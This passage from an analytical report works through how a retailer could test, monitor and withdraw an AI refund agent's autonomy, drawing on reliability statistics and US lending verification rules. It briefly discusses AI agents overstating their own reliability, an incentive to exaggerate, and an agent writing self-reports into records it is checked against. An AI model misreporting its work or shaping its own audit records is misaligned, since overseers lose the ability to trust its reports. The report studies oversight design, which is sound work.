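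The 12 refunds should count as failures when the retailer decides whether to grant autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues treat a skipped identity check as a violation even when the customer turns out to be genuine, because an impostor could get through the same gap. The retailer should decide what counts as a failure before the test, since afterwards it will know which answer lets the agent pass.

The definition also has to cover refunds that the agent refers to an employee. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a system's behaviour as reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent that referred every refund would then have a perfect record. The retailer should report the share of cases referred alongside the error rate, and count only the refunds that the agent would have decided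 alone.

### How many error-free cases are needed

Suppose the agent's true error rate is *e* and that one refund's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance of *n* correct refunds in a row is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The retailer wants a test that an agent with an error rate of *e* would pass only 5% of the time, so it sets

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*).

An agent that passes has shown, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below *e*. This means that an agent with an error rate of *e* or higher would pass at most 5% of the time. The chance that a passing agent's error rate is below *e* may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many of the agents that take the test have error rates of *e* or higher.

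| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Time needed at 1,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 months |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 250 years |

The retailer needs a different test for each size of refund. If each review costs $3, the agent saves money on small refunds only if it gets fewer than 5% wrong, and on large ones only if it gets fewer than 1% wrong. The tests therefore require 59 error-free small refunds and 299 error-free large ones. Large refunds are probably rarer, and if they make up 50 of the 1,000 refunds a month, the large-refund test takes six months. Success on small refunds can't replace that test unless the retailer has evidence that the agent handles both kinds equally well.

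If employees miss some errors, the agent's record looks better than it should. If they notice only 80% of wrong refunds, an agent with a true error rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 0.8%. The retailer then has to rule out an apparent rate of 0.8%, which takes 373 error-free cases instead of 299. For small refunds, the number rises from 59 to 74.

A test that allows no errors also fails some good agents. An agent that gets only one refund in a thousand wrong has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. If the retailer allowed one error, it would need 473 cases to rule out a 1% error rate, but the same agent would pass 92% of the time.

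The retailer has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it plans for 299 cases but extends the test to 473 when an error turns up, an agent with a 1% error rate gets a second chance, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### When cases resemble each other

The formula assumes independent cases, but refund claims often come in clusters. A faulty batch of kettles might produce ten nearly identical claims. If the agent handles one correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so the ten claims provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

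Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let *m* be the number of cases in each group and *ρ* the correlation between outcomes in the same group, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they all succeed or fail together. Then *n* cases are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 300 refunds in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the refunds count as about 107. If all 300 are right, the retailer can rule out an error rate above about 2.8%, but not one of 1%. It would need about 840 such refunds to do that.

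The retailer can't estimate the correlation from a record without errors, because every group has the same error count of zero. It has to either use an estimate from earlier records that contain errors, or avoid the problem by testing one refund from each of many products.

Repeated attempts at the same task can provide much less evidence of reliability than attempts at new tasks. The Princeton researchers ran 26 airline tasks five times each, or 130 attempts. If repeats were as informative as new tasks, a perfect score would rule out an error rate above 2.3% on tasks of that kind. If all five attempts at a task always had the same result, a perfect score would rule out only rates above 11%. The repeats are still useful for measuring consistency, which is why the researchers ran them.

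Dependence also weakens the protection a second AI system can provide. Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and a checking agent misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, only 0.2% of refunds are both wrong and unnoticed. But *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If the checker misses half of the refund agent's errors, that rate rises to 1%. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate error rates would be misleading.

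### What the agent's own claim could add

Suppose the agent says it handles large refunds with an error rate below 1%. By Bayes' rule, the weight of this claim depends on how much more often reliable agents make it than unreliable ones. If 90% of reliable agents and 80% of unreliable ones would make the claim, hearing it multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A retailer that initially thought the agent was 50% likely to be reliable should raise that to about 53%.

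The retailer could also express the weight of the agent's claim as a number of past successes. If it starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after *n* error-free cases the chance that the next one is right is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the error rate is still above *e* is (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹. For an error rate of 1%, that chance falls below 5% after 298 error-free cases, one fewer than before because the starting assumption has the same effect as one success. If the retailer credits the agent's claim as 100 past successes, it needs only 198 error-free cases.

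This saves 100 trials, but the credit is very generous. The retailer would otherwise start with a 1% chance that the agent's error rate is below 1%, and the credit raises that chance to 64% before anyone has checked a refund.

Such a credit has to be based on the record of earlier claims. Counting a claim as *k* successes implies an expected error rate of 1/(*k* + 2), which is about 1% when *k* is 100. The retailer would have to know that when this agent made similar claims about other kinds of work, its error rates averaged about 1%. If they averaged 5%, the claim would count as 1/0.05 − 2 = 18 successes. This calculation is simplified because it ignores how widely the error rates varied.

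The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues measured suggests that many claims would earn little credit, and an incentive to exaggerate could reduce that credit further. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about software developers, who they say have made many strong claims for their methods with little evidence. They accept that strong prior beliefs can reduce the need for testing, but only if those beliefs have a scientific foundation.

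### Failures too rare to test for

Some mistakes would be unacceptable even once in a million refunds. The agent might reveal another customer's bank details, for example, or a fraudster might trick it into paying the same claim thousands of times. Showing that such mistakes are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million error-free cases, which a retailer with 1,000 refunds a month would need 250 years to collect.

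Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

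Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion, also in 1993, by asking what a failure-free test can prove. If software has run for *t* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without a failure is only 50%. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of getting through the next thousand, and are weak evidence about the next million. The same difficulty arises with the mileage needed to prove that driverless cars are safe.

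Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their one-in-a-billion requirement would take about 1.1 million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that receives a single input a day. The retailer's refund system might qualify, since the retailer could simulate far more refund requests than it receives.

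But someone also has to decide whether each simulated refund was right. At $3 each, having employees check 3 million refunds would cost about $9 million. An automatic checker would be cheaper, but a mistake in it could hide the same error in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have made much longer tests possible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the judge of correctness can be trusted. The errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks show that this doubt applies to AI benchmarks too. Simulated customers may also be less inventive than real fraudsters.

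The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget, and Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal one. In practice, the retailer can limit the damage with controls that don't rely on the agent. If the payment software caps total refunds at $2,000 a day, the agent can't wrongly pay out more than that in a day, whatever its error rate. If the agent has no access to bank details, it can't reveal them. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend permission checks that the agent cannot waive. These controls are much simpler than the agent, so the retailer can test them more thoroughly.

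### When the agent or the work changes

A test result describes one version of the agent, using particular tools on a particular mix of refunds. Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. When the model, instructions, tools or workflow change, the retailer should record the change and retest whatever it affects. They apply the same rule to systems that modify themselves, so each lasting change an agent makes to its own configuration would count as a new version.

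As with recalibration, a different mix of refunds can make an old record misleading. Suppose the agent gets 0.2% of lost-parcel refunds and 4% of damaged-goods refunds wrong. If nine in ten test cases are lost parcels and the rest are damaged goods, its overall error rate is 0.58%. If the mix shifts to half and half, the rate rises to 2.1%. A retailer that has recorded errors separately for each kind of refund can recalculate the overall rate without a new test, as long as it has enough cases of each.

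A new model is harder to assess, because the old error rates may no longer hold for any kind of refund. The developer's history helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to a development method that has succeeded all *n* times it was used. If a developer's last five versions all met the retailer's standard, the chance that the next one does is 6/7, or 86%. This figure is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

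The retailer could run the new version on stored refunds whose correct outcomes it knows. This takes little work, because employees need to review only the decisions that differ from the stored ones. But if the developer has used those refunds to improve the agent, success on them is no longer independent evidence, and the retailer needs cases that the developer hasn't seen.

Even a correction made during the test creates a new version. Suppose the agent makes an error on its 200th refund and the developer rewrites its instructions. The new wording may fix that error and cause another, so the 199 earlier successes don't fully carry over. The cautious policy is to restart the count after the correction. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only another long run without failures can give confidence that a repair has added no new fault.

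Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In test records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed for a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 3.6 times as long after the 130th failure as after the 40th, but reaching the 130th failure took almost 12 times as much total testing as reaching the 40th. Developers find and fix common faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find.

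### When to withdraw autonomy

Because conditions change, the retailer should keep checking after it grants autonomy. One workable rule is to audit a random sample of 200 refunds each month and suspend the agent's autonomy if six or more are wrong. The table compares this rule with a stricter and a looser one, assuming errors are independent.

| Suspend at | Chance of suspension in a month, 1% error rate | 2% error rate | 4% error rate |
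|---|---|---|---|
| 4 errors | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| 6 errors | 2% | 21% | 81% |
| 8 errors | 0.1% | 5% | 55% |

Under the six-error rule, an agent with a 1% error rate has about an 18% chance of being suspended unnecessarily within a year. An agent whose error rate has risen to 4% keeps its autonomy for just over a month on average, while one at 2% keeps it for almost five months. The four-error rule would suspend the 2% agent much sooner, but it would also suspend the 1% agent about every seven months.

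The rule suits small refunds. Suppose the retailer pays 1,000 of them a month and audits them after payment for $600. At a 1% error rate, wrong refunds cost another $600, for a total of $1,200, compared with $3,000 for reviewing every refund in advance. At 4%, wrong refunds cost $2,400, so the total is $3,000 and autonomy saves nothing. Auditing therefore lowers the highest acceptable error rate from 5% to 4%.

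For large refunds, even a 2% error rate is too high, and the rule would usually take months to detect it. The retailer may also have fewer than 200 large refunds to audit in a month. It would have to audit every large refund, accept slower detection or keep requiring approval.

A monthly count also leaves out earlier months. An agent that made five errors every month would never trigger the rule, although its error rate over three months would be 2.5% (15 errors in 600 audits). The retailer could add a second rule that suspends the agent at 12 errors in any three months. In a given three-month period, this rule would suspend an agent with a 1% error rate about 2% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate about 54% of the time. Pan and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of this kind, and warn that failures in real records often come in clusters, so actual counts will vary more than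 these calculations suggest. Six errors with one cause, such as a misread policy clause, may not mean that the agent has become less reliable overall, but they are a good reason to stop it until someone fixes the cause.

Some violations should lead to suspension before the count reaches six. If the agent reveals a customer's bank details even once, the retailer should suspend it immediately, for the same reason that the Princeton researchers kept safety out of their average. Once the retailer or the developer changes the agent to fix the problem, it is a new version and has to pass the original test again.

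## What do lenders take on an applicant's word, and what must they verify?

Lenders faced the retailer's problem long before AI agents existed. A loan applicant wants permission to spend the lender's money and gains from describing their own finances favourably. Under US law, a mortgage lender must check an applicant's income against outside records, while a credit card company can often accept the figure on the form.

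Most of the relevant rules are in two federal regulations, both overseen by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Regulation B governs how lenders evaluate applicants. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Regulation Z implements the Truth in Lending Act and covers, among other things, whether borrowers can afford to repay.

### From application to monitoring

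The CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* (2026) explains that lenders may decide what to ask applicants. A credit card application typically covers income, employment and housing costs. The lender then orders a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. The application is complete once the lender has all the information it regularly considers, including any credit report, and the lender must make a reasonable effort to collect it.

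The bureau's record comes from other businesses, so the applicant can't simply make it up. But it can have gaps, because Regulation B doesn't require lenders to report accounts to a bureau. The lender must also consider credit history that no bureau holds if the applicant asks and it is a kind the lender would otherwise count.

A scoring system then converts this information into points, and the lender compares the total with a pass mark. To see where the pass mark might fall, suppose a card earns the lender $300 if the customer repays and loses it $3,000 if the customer defaults. These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are made up. If the chance of default is *q*, lending is profitable on average when

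(1 − *q*) × 300 > *q* × 3,000, which means *q* < 300/3,300, or about 9%.

If 8% of past customers with 135 to 144 points defaulted, and 11% of those with 125 to 134 points, the lender would set the pass mark at 135. It might still have an employee review applicants in the lower range, which the CFPB calls a "gray band", because further information could show which of them are good risks. Some lenders also automatically refuse applicants because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy.

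A successful applicant receives a credit limit and can borrow up to it without applying again. Raising the limit takes a new decision. The lender watches whether the customer pays on time. It may periodically ask for updated information, but it may not use the customer's retirement or a change in marital status as the reason for asking.

| Step | What the applicant supplies | What comes from elsewhere |
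|---|---|---|
| Application | Income, employment, housing costs | Nothing yet |
| Credit record | Any history missing from the bureau's record | Other lenders' reports of debts and payments |
| Score | Stated income, if the system uses it | The bureau's record, and points based on how earlier customers repaid |
| Pass mark | Nothing | The lender's past profits and losses |
| Credit limit | The amount requested | The lender's estimate of what the applicant can repay |
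| Monitoring | Updated income, if the lender asks | Payments on the account and new bureau reports |

The applicant's own statements matter mostly at the start. Lenders can also accept some statements that have little to do with the risk of default. For example, a lender may take a business applicant's word for its revenue when deciding which notification rules apply.

### What makes a scoring system statistically sound

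Regulation B defines a class of scoring systems that it calls "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the text of the regulation, sets four conditions:

1. The data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
2. The purpose of the system must be to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing losses from bad debts.
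3. The developers must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate the system.
4. The lender must revalidate the system periodically and adjust it when necessary to keep its predictions accurate.

The Federal Reserve Board's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), contains the same conditions.

The first condition is hard to meet because a lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them, so its records contain no outcomes for the applicants it refused. A system based only on accepted customers may predict poorly for people who resemble the refused ones. The lender can't audit refused applications afterwards, as the retailer can with its unreviewed refunds, but it could estimate how those applicants would have behaved, find out how they repaid other lenders, or approve a few applicants below the pass mark as a test.

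Validation means testing a scoring method on cases that were not used to build it. The CFPB requires lenders to repeat it often enough to meet professional statistical standards, but doesn't set a specific interval. One of the two checks it suggests is to calculate the delinquency rate, the share of customers who have fallen behind on payments, for each range of scores. Suppose the default rate among customers with 135 to 144 points has risen from 8% to 12%. The lender used to earn an average of $36 on each of these accounts (0.92 × $300 − 0.08 × $3,000) and now loses $96. If default rates have risen in every range but higher scorers still default less often, the score ranks people correctly and the lender can respond by raising the pass mark. If higher scorers now default more often than lower ones, the method is assigning points incorrectly.

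The second check compares recent applicants with those in the validation sample. Lenders often use the population stability index for this. If *e* is the share of the validation sample in a score range and *a* is the share of recent applicants in it, the index is the sum over all ranges of

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*).

Suppose 60% of the original applicants scored 135 or more, 15% were in the grey band and 25% scored lower, and the shares are now 40%, 20% and 40%. The index is then 0.081 + 0.014 + 0.070, or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.1 and 0.25 call for a closer look. The index gives an early warning, since it can take months or years for enough customers to default to test the predictions, but it doesn't show whether they have become less accurate.

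Many lenders buy a scoring system or develop one from several lenders' pooled data. Regulation B allows this if the system meets the same four conditions. A new lender with too few customers to validate the system can start using it based on its results at other lenders, but must validate it once it has enough experience of its own. If the system fails that test, it no longer qualifies for that lender, however well it predicts for others.

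### What the definition permits

The definition only governs how a lender may use an applicant's age. A system that meets the four conditions may award points for age, provided that applicants aged 62 or over receive at least as many as the most favoured younger group. Regulation B classes every other system as "judgmental", even if it is fully automatic. A lender using a judgmental system may consider age only where it bears on something specific, such as whether an applicant will retire before the loan ends.

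*Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, an article on the trade website BankersOnline, explains that lenders may legally use a system that fails to meet the definition if it ignores age. The conditions therefore set a standard of evidence for using one sensitive piece of information, the applicant's age, and not for lending in general.

The CFPB's final rule of April 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), made major changes to Regulation B but left the four conditions in the definition unchanged. It removed a warning from the commentary on the definition that applicants could challenge even neutral scoring factors under the "effects test", which determines whether a practice falls disproportionately on a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose a system gives points for owning a home, so the lender refuses one ethnic group more often. Under the amended rule,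 this is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied the factor as a proxy for ethnicity, intending to advantage or disadvantage people.

The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no language about effects, and that the earlier rule relied on congressional committee reports. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this Act allows challenges based on effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026, arguing that it does. They didn't ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports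 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from an organisation that represents them.

A court could restore the effects test without altering the four conditions, because a score can predict defaults well and still lead to very unequal refusal rates.

### Income that the lender must check

The U.S. Code's *Minimum standards for residential mortgage loans* requires lenders to verify any income or assets they rely on to determine whether a borrower can repay. They can use tax returns, W-2 forms (employers' annual pay reports), payroll receipts, bank records, or other reasonably reliable third-party documents. Congress gave protection against fraudulent reporting as a reason for checking income history.

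Regulation Z puts this duty into practice in section 1026.43(c). The CFPB (2013) listed eight factors that mortgage lenders generally have to consider:

- current or reasonably expected income or assets
- current employment
- the monthly payment on the mortgage
- the payment on any other loan taken out at the same time
- related costs, such as property taxes
- existing debts, alimony and child support
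- monthly debts as a share of income, or the income left after paying them
- credit history

Lenders can decide how to weigh these factors, but they generally have to verify the information with reasonably reliable third-party records. The *QM ATR Supporting Statement*, a CFPB document, describes the rule as banning closed-end home loans (those for a fixed sum) unless the lender has made a reasonable, good-faith determination, from verified and documented information, that the borrower can repay. One exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers certain loans to households below an income limit, if the lender follows written procedures to determine that the borrower has a reasonable ability to repay.

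Lenders must verify only the income they rely on. If an applicant's salary is enough to support the loan, the lender can disregard a claim about freelance earnings without checking it.

Even some of the records lenders accept, such as tax returns, begin as the applicant's own statements. People who overstate their income on a tax return will usually pay more tax, so the return is credible in much the same way as an AI agent's admission of a fault, which can count against the agent.

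### Income that the lender may take as stated

Card issuers have more freedom. Section 1026.51 of Regulation Z requires them to consider whether an applicant can make the minimum payments, but they may often rely on the income the applicant states. Under Regulation B, according to the CFPB, a lender may ignore income altogether or score the total the applicant states without assessing whether it is reliable.

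A lender may also examine each source of income and count only what it finds reliable. When it assesses part-time earnings, pensions, alimony, public assistance and certain other kinds of income, it must rely on the applicant's own circumstances, not on statistics about a group. For example, it can't reject alimony because many former spouses stop paying, but it can ask how long this applicant has been receiving it and whether a court ordered it. If the lender doesn't assess one of these sources, it must treat that income as reliable.

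A lender also cannot use a prohibited basis, such as race, to choose which applicants to check. Asking a minority applicant for more documents than a similar non-minority applicant is unlawful discrimination. A lender that wants to check only some applicants needs a neutral rule, such as checking everyone who requests a limit above $10,000.

### Why mortgages and cards differ

The size of the possible loss explains much of the difference. Suppose a share *s* of applicants overstate their income so much that the lender would refuse them if it knew the truth, and that each of them has a chance *q* of defaulting. Let *L* be the loss from a default and *R* the profit from a customer who repays. Checking everyone then saves the lender an average of

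*s* × (*qL* − (1 − *q*)*R*)

per applicant, before the cost of the check. The second term is there because some of the people it refuses would have repaid.

| | Card | Card with a low starting limit | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a default | $3,000 | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| Profit if the customer repays | $300 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Average saving from a check, if *s* = 5% and *q* = 20% | $18 | $6 | $400 |

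If a check costs $40, the mortgage lender should make it and the card issuer shouldn't. The middle column shows the effect of control over the limit. A card issuer can start with a small limit and raise it once the customer has made some payments, so it gradually relies on actual repayments instead of stated income. It can also lower the limit later, though this doesn't recover money already borrowed. A mortgage lender usually pays out the whole sum at the start.

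Checking an applicant's income takes staff time and delays the application. A homebuyer expects to spend weeks on paperwork, but someone applying for a card in a shop may give up if asked for a tax return. Cheap electronic access to payroll records would weaken this argument for trusting stated income. At $10 per check, verifying the income of every applicant for the ordinary card would pay for itself.

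The calculation also depends on how many people exaggerate, which may change once they learn that nobody checks. For the ordinary card, a $40 check becomes worthwhile when *s* passes 40/360, or about 11%. An issuer that accepts stated income can verify a random sample to find out whether it is near that point.

However, a lender's own profit can't fully explain the mortgage rule, because then lenders would verify income without a law. A borrower who can't repay may lose their home, and the lender doesn't factor in that harm. The company that approves the loan may also sell it, so the loan's buyer bears the loss if the borrower defaults.

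### Mortgages without proof of income

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many US borrowers took out mortgages with little or no proof of income, known in the industry as "liar's loans". *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) uses a large national mortgage bank's loan records to study delinquency between 2004 and 2008. Borrowers with low-documentation loans fell behind more often than those with full documentation. Most of this gap remained after the researchers accounted for recorded borrower and loan characteristics, which they took as a sign that some of the recorded information was false. Loans arranged by outside brokers also performed worse than those the bank made directly, but recorded characteristics explained most of that difference.

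An unexplained gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. People with irregular earnings may choose a low-documentation loan because their income is hard to prove, and they may also be more likely to miss a payment. A broker who earns a fee for each completed loan also has a reason to inflate an applicant's stated income, so any exaggeration isn't necessarily the borrower's.

Mian and Sufi (2017), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications*, estimated how much homebuyers overstated their income growth. For each ZIP code, they took the growth between 2002 and 2005 in the income that homebuyers reported on mortgage applications and subtracted the growth in the income that residents reported to the tax authority. The gap was largest in areas with low incomes and low credit scores, and the areas with large gaps later had high default rates.

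This method has a different weakness. New buyers may earn more than an area's existing residents, so their reported incomes could grow faster than residents' incomes without any false statements. Mian and Sufi answer that independent measures of mortgage fraud were high in the same areas. The link with defaults is harder to interpret because unemployment also rose there, which makes it difficult for even honest borrowers to repay.

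Overstatement was probably a real problem, since both studies found evidence of it and they have different weaknesses. Neither measures how many defaults a verification rule would have prevented. Measuring that would require comparing similar borrowers who differed only in whether the lender checked their income.

### Reasons for refusal

Once an application is complete, the CFPB gives the lender 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the applicant its specific reasons or a notice of the right to request them. The same applies to other kinds of "adverse action", such as refusing a request for a higher credit limit or, in many cases, closing an account.

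The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender has to disclose the main factors it scored, even when their connection with repayment isn't obvious, as with the CFPB's example, "age of automobile". The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

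Choosing the main reasons takes some calculation, because a low score can result from many small shortfalls. The CFPB lets the lender compare the applicant's points for each factor with either the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average among all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose the applicant for a card has 90 points and the pass mark is 135.

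| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 75 |
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 52 | 55 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 90 | 137 | 162 |

The first method ranks debt as the main reason, with a shortfall of 22 points, followed by payment history at 15. The second ranks payment history first, with a shortfall of 35, followed by debt at 25. Both describe the same score correctly, but the first is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would have got them over the pass mark.

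When a lender uses both a score and an employee's judgement, its reasons for refusing an applicant must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score was too low, the lender must give factors from the score. If the applicant passed on score but an employee refused them, it must give factors the employee reviewed. If the score fell in the grey band between passing and failing and the applicant was then refused, it must give reasons from both stages.

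To meet this duty, a lender must give its own reasons, such as overdue debts, rather than just say that it used a credit report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose when a decision relied on outside information, and to give the applicant any credit score they used with the key factors that lowered it. Together, the two disclosures help the applicant find an error in the bureau's record and work out whether it affected the decision.

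When a lender must give a reason for an unfavourable decision, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or explaining why that factor matters. Even an accurate reason doesn't show that the decision was a good one. The lender doesn't have to explain the evidence behind an approval and can simply send the card. Applicants approved by mistake have little reason to complain, so lenders have to find those errors through monitoring.

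### Guidance on banks' models

Federal regulators also give banks guidance on managing their models, including credit scores. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

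In the guidance, a "model" is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. This includes a credit score, but not a fixed rule that refuses all minors. How closely a bank should examine a model depends partly on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. Even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it. For example, a score developed for credit cards may mislead a bank that starts using it for car loans, so the regulators recommend further analysis before such a change.

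Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts. Reviewers examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. They compare its output with what happened, which includes backtesting, or checking earlier predictions against later outcomes. The bank also keeps monitoring performance as its products, customers and market conditions change. For example, a card issuer might question why the score includes the age of an applicant's car, compare predicted with actual defaults, and repeat the comparison after unemployment rises.

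Banks would normally finish validating a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, the regulators suggest telling the people concerned about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a bank might use a new score only for cards with low limits until it has enough repayment data.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The regulators mention conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models, but they don't prescribe a structure. They consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation.

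Vendors' models need validation too, even though a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. The bank or an outside reviewer should try to understand the model's design and the data behind it, and should keep comparing its results with outcomes, which doesn't require seeing the code. Regulation B has a similar rule for purchased scoring systems, but a lender must follow that rule if it wants to award points for age.

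SR 26-2, by contrast, creates no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A regulator that finds a weak validation process can now object only if poor management of the model has led to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's notice of the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Banks still have a financial reason to validate their scores.

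The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because, the regulators explain, both are new and changing rapidly. It still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score, but would not cover a system built on a language model that reads applications and decides on loans. The regulators leave each bank to determine suitable controls for excluded systems through its own risk management. The OCC announced in April 2026 that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks manage model risk and use AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request gathers comments from banks and the public but does not create rules.

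## Which lending standards would work for AI systems?

Most of the lending rules on evidence would work for the refund agent with small changes. The difficulties come from the unstated assumption that a borrower will still be the same person next year, will lose something by defaulting, and will leave a payment record whether or not anyone looks for mistakes.

### Evidence from comparable cases

Regulation B's standard for scoring systems first requires data on earlier applicants, both creditworthy and not. For the refund agent, this means data on past refunds, both correct and incorrect, that resemble the ones it will handle. The underlying model's general record isn't enough. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. They argue that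 histories are comparable only within a defined role, which fixes the type of task and limits the agent's permissions.

In the researchers' simulated portfolio, an insurer that charged one price for every use of a product overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. The researchers chose the loss figures, so the exact amounts mean little, but the retailer has the same problem because risk depends on how the agent is used. Another shop's results with the same agent are weak evidence if that shop has a simpler returns policy or doesn't let the agent make payments.

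Regulation B also requires a lender that buys a scoring system to validate it on its own customers once the lender has enough of them. The retailer can do this sooner, because it can compare the agent's proposals with employees' decisions within days, while a lender has to wait months for repayments. Until the retailer has made that comparison, the developer's figures from other shops could justify at most a small starting limit.

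Periodic revalidation may be enough for a lender, whose customers usually change gradually. The retailer also has to retest its agent after each change, because the developer can change it on any day. The retailer's contract should require the developer to announce changes in advance and keep the old version running until the retailer has tested the new one.

### Records that the agent can't write

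Mortgage lenders must verify the income they rely on, and can disregard any other income. A retailer could treat its AI agent's statements the same way. If a refund depends on a parcel being lost, the retailer's software should confirm the loss with the courier. Nobody needs to check the agent's comment that the customer seemed honest unless it affects the decision.

A record counts as outside evidence only if the agent can't write to it. If the agent enters "photo inspected" in the case file, an employee who later checks the file to see whether the agent inspected the photo is reading a self-report. The courier and the payment system should create the records, and the agent should only be able to read them.

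### Starting limits and reasons

A card issuer can start with a low limit and raise it as the borrower repays. The retailer could similarly let the agent pay up to $300 a day in small refunds, with the cap set in the payment software. A good record under that cap supports a higher daily total of small refunds, but not permission to pay large ones. Lenders face the same problem in "bust-out" fraud, in which a borrower repays small debts to get a high limit and then disappears with the money. The agent could cause a similar loss without planning to, because large refunds may attract more skilful fraudsters than it has handled before.

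The duty to give reasons for a refusal needs more adaptation. Reasons help a rejected loan applicant correct an error or improve their finances. A refund agent has no comparable interest, but its developer could use a reason such as "4% of damaged-goods refunds were wrong" to fix the product. The retailer should take the reason from its own test results, not from the agent's explanation of its mistakes. It should also retest the agent on cases the developer hasn't seen.

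A lender can approve a card without explaining why, but for autonomy it would be more useful to require reasons for approval than for refusal. Mistakenly refusing autonomy only causes some unnecessary reviews, while mistakenly granting it can let wrong refunds through for months. The retailer should therefore record the evidence behind each grant, including the version tested and the kinds of refund covered, so that someone can later check whether that evidence still applies.

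### A new model under an old name

A credit record stays with a person for years. Their circumstances may change, but a lender can assume some continuity in their habits and obligations. With an AI agent, the developer can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the same name, account and login, so the agent's record would describe a model it no longer uses.

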